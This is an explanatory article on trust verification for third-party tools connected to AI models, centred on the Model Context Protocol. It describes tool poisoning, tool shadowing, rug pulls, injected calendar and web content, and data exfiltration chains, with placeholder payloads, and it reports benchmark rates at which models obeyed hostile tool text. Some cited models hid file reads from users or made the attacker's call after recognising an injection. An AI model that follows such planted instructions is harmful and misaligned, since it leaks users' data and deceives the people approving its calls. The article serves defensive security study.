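# Trust verification for third-party tools connected to AI models, including the Model Context Protocol

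## What happens when a model calls a third-party tool, and who has to be trusted?

A language model produces text, so it needs an ordinary program to look up the weather, search a company's files or send an email, and then return the result. Engineers call such a program, or a single function within it, a tool. A third-party tool comes from someone other than the maker of the model or of the application around it. Almost anyone can publish one, and people connect these tools to assistants that can already read their email and edit their code.

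Trust verification covers the checks that a user, a company or an application makes before and while using a third-party tool. Many of these checks come from older software practice, in which publishers sign their packages, and companies keep lists of permitted programs and log what those programs do. Asking the user to approve each action matters more here than for most software, because a model decides when to run the tool and what to send it.

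The usual way to connect a model to outside tools is now the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages between AI applications and the programs that serve them. A forerunner was ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023 and retired in 2024. Anthropic published MCP on 25 November 2024, according to the *Overview* in the documentation of CAMEL-AI, an open-source agent project. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes MCP's growth from a local tool for single users into the de facto standard for connecting agents to business software. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and Block. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).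 In their release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers put downloads of the main developer kits at close to half a billion a month, but automated builds inflate such figures, so they are a poor guide to the number of users.

### A weather lookup, message by message

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software: the host, the server and the client. The host is the application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, that runs the model and controls which tools it may use. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server. If Visual Studio Code connects to two servers, it creates two clients, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*. The model has no direct connection to any server. The host controls what the model reads and what happens to its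 output.

Suppose a user wants to know the weather in New York, and the host has a connection to a server with a weather tool. The messages below come from Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, a chapter of the current specification, with some text left out and a few fields in a different order. They follow JSON-RPC, a convention in which each request names a method and carries a number that the response repeats. The client starts by asking which tools the server has:

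```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/list",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server answers with a list of tool definitions, here only one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
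      "name": "get_weather",
      "description": "Get current weather information for a location",
      "inputSchema": {
        "required": ["location"],
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "location": { "type": "string" }
        }
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The input schema formally describes the arguments the tool accepts, in this case one required piece of text. The last two fields let the client treat the list as fresh for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) and let systems that serve several users share a stored copy.

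The host then gathers the tool definitions from all connected servers and places them in the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes. Some hosts with many servers load definitions only when needed. MCP has no rules for how a host manages this context. The context now contains the host's own instructions, the user's question, and a sentence by the weather server's author describing what `get_weather` does. The model picks the tool based on that sentence and the schema, usually without seeing the tool's code.

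The model then writes out, in a structured form, the name of the tool and the arguments it wants. The host intercepts this output and hands it to the right client, which sends the tool call. The metadata block from the first request belongs in this one too, but the specification's example omits it for brevity:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "arguments": { "location": "New York" },
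    "name": "get_weather"
  }
}
```

Before sending it, the host can stop and ask the user. The maintainers write that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call. In the language of technical standards that word marks a strong recommendation, and a host that skips the question still conforms to the protocol. If nobody objects, the server runs its code and returns a tool result:

```json
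{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "isError": false,
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Temperature: 72°F\nConditions: Partly cloudy"
    }]
  }
}
```

The host adds this text to the conversation, and the model uses it to answer the user.

In this exchange, the server received only the words "New York" from the conversation, along with some technical metadata. This follows a design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) that servers should neither read the whole conversation nor see into other servers. The host enforces this rule. But the model fills in the arguments, and the schema accepts any text as a location. If the model had written the user's home address there, the server would have received it.

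A server can also request more information before it completes a call. It returns a result of type `input_required`, the host shows the request to the user, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. In the specification's example, the weather tool requests the user's GitHub username. The example is meant to show the format, but it also shows that the protocol doesn't determine whether a weather tool should have that information.

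The metadata block in the first request reflects the main change of July 2026, which made the protocol stateless, meaning a server can handle each request without remembering earlier ones. Under the November 2025 version, a client had to open with a handshake, and a remote server could issue a session number for the client to repeat in every later request. The new version removes both. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) shows the old and new messages side by side. The maintainers made the change mainly so that any copy of a busy server could answer any request, but it has some bearing on trust. The method and the tool's name now also appear in the headers of a web request, where a company's gateway can read them without opening the message itself. Under a rule listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's tool list may no longer vary from one connection to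 the next, though it may still vary with the caller's credentials and change over time. A dishonest server can ignore the rule.

### Why text from a tool can act as a command

During the weather lookup, the server's tool description and result both entered the model's context. An ordinary weather app that receives "72°F" displays it. Because the app's code is separate from the data it handles, nothing in that string can make the app do something else unless its programmer made a mistake. A language model has no such firm separation. It reads the host's instructions, the user's question and the server's text as one sequence, and it has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers train models to give some sources more weight than others, but models don't always do so.

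Prompt injection exploits this. It occurs when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. For example, the weather result might continue after "Partly cloudy" with an instruction to find the user's latest invoice and include its contents in the next weather query. If the model complied, it would produce a well-formed tool call, and the client would send it.

An attack can come from someone other than the server's author. A tool that fetches web pages or support tickets returns whatever strangers have written there, including hostile text, even when it works as intended. Separating the servers doesn't help much here. The host keeps one server from reading another's messages, but text from both enters the same context, and the model can pass information from one server to the other in its tool-call arguments.

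### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's own computer. The Model Context Protocol guide to connecting local servers uses the example of a server that reads and writes files. The user adds an entry for the server to a settings file of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. The next time Claude Desktop starts, it runs a command that fetches the server's package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and launches the server. The command includes an option that confirms the installation automatically.

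The same entry lists the folders that the server may open, but the host only passes this list to the server as an argument, and the server's own code has to honour it. According to the guide, the server "runs with your user account permissions", so a malicious program in its place could open any file that the user can, unless something else confines it. It could do so before any tool call, because its code runs as soon as the host starts it. Unlike prompt injection, this attack doesn't depend on the model following malicious instructions. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network.

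Some local servers can use the user's logins as well as their files. Anthropic's desktop extensions are installable packages that run MCP servers on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's *Deploying enterprise-grade MCP servers with desktop extensions*, they use the user's existing company login and browser sessions. This spares an organisation a good deal of setup, but it also lets the program act on services where the user has already signed in.

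A remote server runs on someone else's computer and usually serves many clients over the internet. The error-monitoring company Sentry, for instance, hosts its own. A remote server has no direct access to the user's disk. It receives the arguments of each call and any credentials the user has granted it. However, the user cannot inspect the program. The operator can replace the code between two calls, and if the replies keep the same form, nothing on the user's side will reveal the change.

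The distinction between local and remote servers is less clear in practice, because a local server often depends on a remote service. For example, a weather server running on a laptop has to fetch temperatures from a remote service, and it may send the user's location with the request.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application. For the weather lookup, the user relies on the maker of the host to route the call correctly, on the developer of the model to have trained it to choose sensibly, and on the author of the server. If the server is local, the user also relies on the package library and the developers of any components its author reused. If it is remote, the user also relies on its operator. In both cases, the user relies on the weather service, whose text reaches the model.

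### Plugins, skills and servers

Two other kinds of add-on raise similar problems but deliver different things to the model. A ChatGPT plugin supplied a written description of a web service, then the service's replies. The code stayed with the publisher, much as it does with a remote MCP server. An MCP server delivers tool definitions and results, and can also offer documents and ready-made prompts.

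An agent skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts. It might tell a model how a certain company formats its quarterly reports. The model first sees a short summary of the skill and reads the rest when a task requires it. The host may also let the model run any scripts. A host can try to teach the model to treat a tool result as data and never as a command. That defence is not available for a skill, because the user installs the skill so that the model will follow it.

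The categories have begun to merge. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers list an extension named Skills over MCP that lets a server supply such instructions. In some coding assistants, a "plugin" is a bundle that contains both skills and MCP servers.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Much software verification relies on two cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a slight change gives a completely different one. For example, under the common hash function SHA-256, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with `d7a8fbb3`, but with a full stop added at the end of the sentence, it begins with `ef537f25`. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who has recorded a package's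 hash can therefore check later whether a copy is identical, without comparing the files line by line. This also works for a tool definition, which is only text.

A publisher can use a digital signature to show where a file came from, which a hash alone cannot do. The publisher has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. Signing software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If an attacker alters a single byte, the check fails, and without the private key the attacker cannot make a new signature that passes.

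A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed that exact file. Linking the key to a person or company requires separate evidence, and a correctly signed file can still be harmful. A remote server gives the user no program file to check. The client can verify that it has reached the right web domain and can hash the tool definitions it receives, but it cannot inspect the code that runs on the server.

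### Four questions about one tool

People who ask whether a tool is trustworthy may mean any of four things, and evidence about one often doesn't settle any of the others.

Anyone connecting a model to a third-party server may want to know who published it. Model Context Protocol messages are little help, because each server supplies its own name. The protocol's specification warns that these names may not be unique and that clients should not rely on them to tell servers apart. More reliable evidence has to come from outside these messages, such as from a registry account, a web domain or a signing key. Correctly identifying the publisher still doesn't guarantee that the server is safe, since a reputable publisher can write careless code or lose control of its account.

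Users may want to know whether the program they run is the one somebody reviewed, since a security team may have read a different version of the package. The settings entry in the filesystem guide names a package but no version, so it doesn't determine which release will start. Comparing hashes shows whether a local file is identical to the reviewed one. A customer of a remote server generally has to take the operator's word for what code it runs.

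A tool may also not behave as described. The description is the author's claim, and no step in the weather lookup compared it with the code. A tool could report the temperature accurately for a year while copying every location to a third party. Review or testing may catch this, although a program can behave differently on a later date or for a particular user. Servers can also attach labels about a tool's behaviour, but under the specification, clients are to distrust these labels unless they already trust the server.

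The last question is whether the user wants this particular call, which good answers to the other questions don't settle. An email tool from a known company that has a valid signature, runs the reviewed code and works exactly as described will still send a confidential file to a stranger if a prompt injection leads the model to request it. Under the principles in Model Context Protocol (2025), users must "explicitly consent to and understand" all operations. This standard is demanding because the person approving a call has to know what it will do and why the model is requesting it now.

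## How can a third-party tool cause harm?

A third-party tool can harm its user through the text it gives the model or through the code it runs. Different attacks defeat different checks, so it helps to identify which of the four questions (publisher, program, behaviour, intended call) has a bad answer in each case.

### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, the attacker controls an MCP server and writes instructions for the model into a tool definition. The name comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), a disclosure by a company that makes security software for agents. Its demonstration used a tool that adds two numbers. As a protocol message, the definition would look roughly like this, with an inert placeholder where the instruction stood:

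```json
{
  "name": "add",
  "description": "Adds two numbers. [PLACEHOLDER: instruction to copy a private file into 'sidenote']",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["a", "b", "sidenote"],
    "properties": {
      "a": { "type": "integer" },
      "b": { "type": "integer" },
      "sidenote": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

Addition doesn't need the `sidenote` argument, which is there to give the model somewhere to put stolen text. Invariant Labs connected the server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The model opened two private files, copied their contents into `sidenote` and called the tool, which returned the correct sum. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include credentials for other servers. The other held an SSH key, which an attacker can use to log in to other computers as the user.

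Cursor showed the user a permission dialog, but it gave only a short summary of the call, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key. The poisoned description also contained an instruction to talk about the mathematics of addition and not to mention the files.

The tool fails on the question of behaviour because it does something that isn't in the description shown to the user. Evidence about the publisher or the program wouldn't reveal this. Hashing the definition wouldn't either, because the harmful text was there from the start and the hash would match at every later check.

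Someone who reads a tool's definition can still miss a malicious instruction in it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the input schema has a description field for each argument, and that the model reads those too. *Model Context Protocol*, a guide by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes text hidden with terminal control codes, which change how a command-line window displays characters. The user sees nothing suspicious in the window, but the model receives the full text. The guide also describes definitions that make the model send the whole conversation to the attacker's server once a trigger phrase appears. The model behaves normally until then, so a short trial of the tool would probably not reveal the attack.

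Invariant Labs showed that its attack is possible but gave no success rate, and models and hosts have changed since April 2025. Later, larger tests measured how often the attack works.

### Tool shadowing, and harm without a call

A poisoned tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. The host puts the tool definitions from all connected servers in the model's context before the model chooses a tool, but approval dialogs appear only when the model makes a call. By then the model has already read the attacker's text. Trail of Bits calls this attack line jumping.

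Text in a tool definition cannot send anything by itself, so the attacker needs the model to misuse another tool. In tool shadowing, that other tool belongs to a different server. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and a malicious one that offers addition. The addition tool's definition gave a false technical explanation of why all email had to go to the attacker's address. When the user asked Cursor to email a different recipient, it sent the message to the attacker without ever using the addition tool.

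The user sees a call to the email tool, as they requested. In the Invariant Labs test, the changed address appeared only in the call's arguments, and the agent never mentioned it. The email tool passes the checks on publisher, program and behaviour. Only the check on whether this was the intended call fails, because of a server that doesn't appear in the call's record. Zealynx's *WhatsApp MCP tool poisoning attack* describes a later Invariant Labs demonstration in which one server's poisoned definitions leaked WhatsApp chat history that another server could read.

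Trail of Bits's claim that line jumping can completely bypass human approval seems too strong in general. A host that requires approval for every call will still require it before sending an email, and if the host displays the recipient in full, the user may notice that it is wrong. But the dialog names a server that the user has reason to trust, so the user is less likely to read it carefully.

### Look-alike names

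An attacker can also copy the name of a legitimate server or tool. A person may install a server called something like "github-mcp-official" from a registry, believing it is official. A copied tool name may also mislead the model, because a tool's name identifies it only within its own server's list, and two connected servers can both offer `send_email`. If the host doesn't distinguish them, for example by adding the server's name to each tool's name, the model may choose the attacker's tool, especially if its description seems to fit the request better.

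In either case, the user sees a familiar name and often gets a working result, because the impostor can pass requests on to the real service and keep a copy. The user's mistake is about who published the tool. Shen and colleagues list such name squatting among the threats supported by real evidence, but the community reports they cite, from the MCP registries Smithery and Glama, are about poisoned tool descriptions.

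Writers don't agree on the terms. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) uses "server shadowing" for servers that imitate trusted ones, whereas Invariant Labs uses "shadowing" for a tool definition that changes how the model uses someone else's tool. The difference matters because unique names and verified publishers would help a lot against imitation, but the malicious server in the email experiment didn't imitate anything.

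### Rug pulls

In a rug pull, an attacker offers a harmless tool, waits for people to approve it, and then changes it. The operator of a remote server can send a different definition the next time a client asks for the list of tools. In the weather example, the client could treat the list as fresh for only five minutes, so a new description could reach the model mid-conversation. The author of a local server can instead release a new version of the package, and users whose settings don't specify a version may get it the next time the server starts.

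An attacker can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it. The user sees no change unless the host compares the new definition with the approved one and asks for approval again. The original approval was reasonable, but the tool now in use is not the one that was reviewed. The attacker can also replace only the code behind the definition, and comparing definitions will not reveal that change.

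A rug pull works well with shadowing. Invariant Labs notes that an attacker can change the definition of an approved but unused tool and steer the agent through the new definition. The visible log will then show only calls to trusted tools. Defences against rug pulls are mostly meant to detect the change or keep the old version in place.

### Hostile text in the results of an honest tool

An attacker who doesn't run a server can still put instructions in content that a legitimate server delivers to the model. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, an ordinary calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. After reading the event, the model may treat the event's description as a request and run the attacker's code.

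To the user, this looks like an assistant checking a calendar. If the host asks for permission to run code, the request comes from a tool the user installed to do that. The calendar server has a known publisher, runs the reviewed code and returned the event accurately, as its description promised. The attack is difficult for trust verification because every check on the server can pass, and only the check on whether the call was intended fails.

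Hostile text can also remain after the conversation in which it arrived. Gaire and colleagues describe attacks that persist through shared files. If the model saves a summary containing the attacker's instruction, it may read that instruction again in a later conversation, in a file that now appears to be the user's own.

### Malicious code in a local server

A local server can be a deliberately harmful program, which the host runs with the user's permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so it can cause harm as soon as it starts. The client and a local server exchange messages over standard input and output (stdio). The policy warns that this channel "is not a sandbox", meaning that it doesn't restrict what the server can do to the computer.

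The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists other ways to achieve the same result. An attacker can put harmful code in the command that starts the server, so the host runs it along with a real installation. An attacker's web page can also make the user's browser send requests to a poorly protected server already running on the same machine.

One-click installation makes the startup command easy to miss. Some hosts let a web page offer a link that adds a server to their settings. A Model Context Protocol proposal noted that Visual Studio Code and Cursor already showed a consent dialog for such links, but that other developers might leave it out unless the rules required it. The guidance now requires hosts with this feature to show the full, exact command and wait for approval. This helps against a harmful startup command, but if the harmful code is inside the package, the user sees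 a normal command with a plausible package name.

Here the program usually does something its description omits. If an attacker has added harmful code to an honest author's package, the program is also no longer the one that was reviewed.

### Ordinary flaws in honest software

Honest authors can write flawed code, and a model can pass an attacker's input straight to it. For example, a tool might convert images by inserting a file name into a command line. If its author forgot to check the name, an attacker can supply one that contains a second command, and the server will run it. Web applications have had this problem for decades. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, cite a study that found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. Other flaws cause harm without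 hostile input. According to Trail of Bits, some servers store keys for online services as plain text in files that every account on the computer can read.

A malicious server may also exploit flaws in the client. During login, a remote server sends the client the web addresses to use. A flawed client may pass one to the operating system in a way that runs part of it as a command. Shen and colleagues describe a critical flaw of this type in mcp-remote, a package that connects local hosts to remote servers.

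In an attack called server-side request forgery, a server gives the client addresses inside the client's own network. If the client runs in a cloud data centre, one such address may return the credentials of the machine it runs on, and an error message may carry them back to the attacker. The Model Context Protocol guidance covers these cases in detail. It also covers the theft of session IDs, which is a risk only for systems on older versions of the protocol because the July 2026 version no longer uses session IDs.

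The user generally sees nothing unusual. The publisher is genuine and someone may well have reviewed the program, but any review missed a way to make it do more than its description allows. A stolen or misused access token can cause similar harm, as in confused-deputy attacks, where a server uses its authority for the wrong person.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an agent leak a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent that meets all three is at risk even if none of its tools is malicious.

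Suppose a host has connected three honest servers. One reads files in the user's documents folder, one fetches web pages, and one sends email but cannot read it. The user asks the assistant to compare the prices on a hotel's web page with the travel budget in the folder.

1. The model calls the file tool and reads the budget. It needs this private data to do the task.
2. It calls the web tool, which returns the hotel's prices followed by text from an attacker: `[PLACEHOLDER: request to find a contract and mail it to an outside address]`.
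3. If the model treats that text as an instruction, it calls the file tool again and reads a contract.
4. It calls the mail tool with the contract in the message.
5. It tells the user whether the hotel fits the budget.

The file server could not contact the attacker, the web server had no access to the contract, and the mail server had never received anything from the hotel's page, but the model connected all three. A security reviewer who checked each server separately could correctly find nothing wrong.

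Taking away one condition breaks the attack, but removing a tool doesn't always take away a condition. Without the web server, the attacker's text never reaches the model, and without the file server, the attacker can steal little apart from the conversation. Removing the mail server may not help, because the web tool also sends data out when it requests a page, and the model could write part of the contract into the page's address. A mail tool that both reads and sends messages can meet all three conditions alone, because the inbox is private and strangers can write to it.

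The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers conclude that "the risk profile is a property of the session, not of any single server". They add that the problem isn't specific to MCP, since a single injected instruction could make any agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, wherever the tool came from. MCP makes risky combinations of tools easy to assemble because users often connect several servers at once.

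A poisoned tool definition can itself supply the untrusted content. A user who has connected only the file and mail servers is fairly safe from strangers' web pages. If they add a weather server whose definition contains hostile text, they meet the third condition, exposure to untrusted content, even if they never ask about the weather.

The labels that servers attach to their tools, such as "read-only" or "reaches outside systems", give a host only limited help in noticing a dangerous combination of tools. A malicious server's labels may be false, and even a true label describes only one tool, while the danger here comes from several used together. The maintainers give the example of an email search tool, which may be harmless or dangerous depending on what else the agent can do. They also report that most hosts treat installation itself as the sign of trust and don't distinguish further.

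Willison's conditions cover only data theft. An attacker who wants to delete files needs only hostile text and a tool that can delete them. Willison writes elsewhere that once an agent combines untrusted input with tools that act for the user, an attacker can direct those tools.

### The dispute over startup commands

In April 2026 a public argument broke out over how hosts start local servers. Most developers don't write this step themselves because the official MCP software kits include a function that runs a command with its arguments and exchanges messages with the resulting program over stdio. Cantina, a security firm, traced the code in the Python kit and found that it passes the configured command directly to the code that creates the new process. The TypeScript kit works the same way.

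The security company OX Security considers this a systemic vulnerability. Its main complaint, in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, is that the function will run any command, whether or not the command starts an MCP server. If the command does something else, the computer still carries it out, and the function returns an error afterwards. This is harmless when the developer has written a fixed command into the application, which OX Security gives as the intended use. It becomes dangerous when the application lets other people fill in the command.

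OX Security found several applications that did. LangFlow, an IBM-owned framework for building AI workflows, accepted such commands from people who hadn't logged in, and OX Security found over 915 copies of it open to the internet. In Windsurf, a code editor, the agent could edit the file that lists its MCP servers, so hostile text could lead it to add an entry. The editor would then run the new command without the user's approval. The company reports that it ran commands on six live platforms and that its work led to ten entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

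Anthropic declined to change the design. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic's reply that the behaviour isn't a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes another reply calling the design "a secure default". The developers of LangChain and FastMCP, two libraries with the same behaviour, also told OX Security that the behaviour was by design or that application authors were responsible for checking their inputs.

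Anthropic has a reasonable case. The function is meant to start a program, and someone who chooses to run a malicious local server has already given its author control. A short list of permitted commands might not help much either, because common launchers can start almost anything. Flowise, another tool for building AI workflows, accepted only certain commands, and OX Security's researchers got past the restriction by passing a different command to a permitted launcher. OX Security presents this as proof that improvised filters fail, but it is also evidence against one of the remedies OX Security proposes, a simple command allow-list in the official kits.

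Anthropic's reply about permission fits only some cases. On a desktop, the person who approves the command usually owns the computer that will run it, but on a hosted platform, an attacker may enter a command that runs on somebody else's computer. According to OX Security, Windsurf gave the user no chance to refuse. The researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers", and the same mistake turned up in many separate projects, which suggests that the function is easy to misuse.

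OX Security's other suggestions are more promising than a list of launchers. Developers could write out complete commands in advance and let users choose only among those. The kits could also reject any other command unless the developer turns on a setting with "unsafe" in its name. The name would warn developers when they create the risk, though the setting wouldn't block an attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* repeats OX Security's estimates of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures need some caution, because the download count includes applications with fixed commands, which this attack doesn't reach, and because OX Security sells a product that looks for the flaw. On the published evidence, the function seems closer to a hazardous design than to a defect in the protocol. Still, a clear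 warning in the official kits would have taken little effort. Anthropic has since updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio, but still leaves the checking to developers.

### Two ways of classifying the threats

Several research groups have tried to list all the threats to MCP, and their lists differ in length and approach. Shen and colleagues examined what an attacker could control in each part of the protocol. They kept only the 38 threats that someone had carried out, in a laboratory or in real use. They sorted these into five groups by type of remedy, so that an engineer can go from a threat to a countermeasure. Poisoned definitions fall into a group whose remedy is to check and clean the definitions, while rug pulls belong with problems of identity and supply chain. The scheme isn't entirely consistent, because the identity and supply chain group also includes ordinary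 web flaws, which signing a package doesn't fix.

Gaire and colleagues distinguish attacks from accidents, but argue that MCP needs one threat model for both, since an attack can cause the model to make a mistake, and a mistake can expose data just as an attack would. In one of their examples of an accident, a model invents the arguments for a tool call and sensitive data ends up in a public log. The method used by Shen and colleagues does not obviously cover this case, because it begins with an adversary.

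This disagreement affects what a company would expect from trust verification. If the list contains only attacks, the company would naturally look for better evidence about tools and their publishers. That evidence wouldn't have kept the data out of the public log, because nothing was wrong with the tool.

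## How often do models obey malicious tools in tests?

Since Invariant Labs' demonstration, researchers have run thousands of tool-poisoning attacks and reported the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. In tests built mainly on poisoned definitions, the rate for individual models has ranged from 0.4% to 72.8%. It depends heavily on the model, but also on how well the researchers wrote the attacks and what they counted as a success.

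### The 2025 baseline

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 45 live MCP servers and 353 of their tools. Each test case pairs a poisoned tool definition with a harmless user request. The paper reports 1,348 cases in total, but its counts by attack type add up to 1,497. The researchers tested 16 models, four of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 20 settings.

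In every case, the poisoned tool only supplied an instruction, which was meant to make the model do harm with a legitimate tool. Some definitions were disguised as a tool the user had asked for, such as a clock, and contained an instruction to read a private key before giving the time. These succeeded in 36.7% of cases on average. Definitions disguised as a security check to run before any file operation succeeded in 26.7%. The most effective definitions contained an instruction to change an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded in 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models miss the change because the call still fits the request.

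An attack counted as a success when the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the attacker's instruction. The score depended only on what the model wrote, so the test had no approval step. Language models drafted the attacks from examples and people checked them, but nobody revised an attack to get past a particular model.

On average, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and lowest for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with reasoning off, at 5.1%. Attacks rarely failed because a model refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually done what the user asked, and it is unclear whether it distrusted the hostile text or overlooked it. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. These counted as failures because the attack was no longer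 hidden, but the hostile text had still changed what the model did.

An attack's success depends heavily on its wording, so a low success rate can mean that the attacks were poor. Wang and colleagues took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for attacks through tool results, and put them into tool definitions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the researchers' own attacks. The InjecAgent instructions contain only a command, whereas an effective poisoned definition also specifies when to act and gives a plausible reason.

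### Current models making real calls

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios, most of them poisoned descriptions, and executed the models' tool calls. The researchers, who work for the software company Dynatrace, connected each model to a malicious server and to an honest one with file and web tools. They planted a secret in a shared folder and set up a web server that acted as the attacker and logged whatever reached it. Each model ran in eleven frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and also through OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. The runs, on 22–24 July 2026, were automated, with no user to refuse a call, and the attacks were fixed.

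Of the 9,215 runs that produced a result, 22.9% were successful attacks. The table gives the rates for half of the models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
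| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The planted secret reached the attacker's web server in 255 runs, or about 3% of those scored. This is a low estimate of what a real attacker could steal, because in about half of the successful attacks the model called a dummy tool on the malicious server. A working tool could have kept whatever the model sent.

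Some models now refuse openly. Over 530 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 issued 223 refusals that cited the poisoned description, far more than any model in MCPTox. But in four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the attacker's call. The provider's content filter blocked at least 68 more Claude Fable 5 runs before the model produced any output, and the researchers excluded these from the model's rate.

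A model may also have a low rate because it is bad at using tools. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox but 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. The attacks were different, which may explain the gap, but R1 may also have rarely made working tool calls in the newer test, which would count as resistance. Shaikh and Montaruli did not check whether the models could complete the tasks without an attack, so their results can't show whether this happened.

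### The software around the model

Nine of the twelve configurations had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the frameworks checked tool definitions for hostile text. The lower rates elsewhere were accidental. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack needed. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios where the attacker copied a legitimate tool's name. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that the choice of model matters most.

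Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They tested poisoned tool definitions in seven finished applications. Six ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and security outcomes differed among those six. The experiment shows that the application can matter, but it barely varied the model, so it cannot support a comparison between the two. Finished applications might differ more than bare frameworks because each gives the model its own instructions, and some of the seven also asked the user to approve calls.

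The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Even in Shaikh and Montaruli's data, the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar frameworks, but averaging over all models hides this difference.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most of these tests involve hostile text in tool results, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoned tool definitions. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with 1,130 attacks from a benchmark it built with the security firm Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and other developers. The attacks came from people trying to break various models, and the selection favoured attacks that worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus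 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%.

The text of these attacks was written before Opus 5 was tested and not revised during the test. Results for the older Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that attackers who can revise their text do better. Attacks on that model succeeded in 1.5% of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs and in 0.5% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios succeeded in 7.03% of attempts. In the browser test, with attacks by professional testers, the rate was 31.5%. The tasks also differ, so adaptation probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

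Opus 5 did much better in the coding test, where 0.56% of attempts succeeded. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and at least one attempt worked in 13 of them. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the attacker had practised on earlier models. Anthropic points out, though, that real attackers rarely know the exact setup or get so many tries without someone noticing.

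### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

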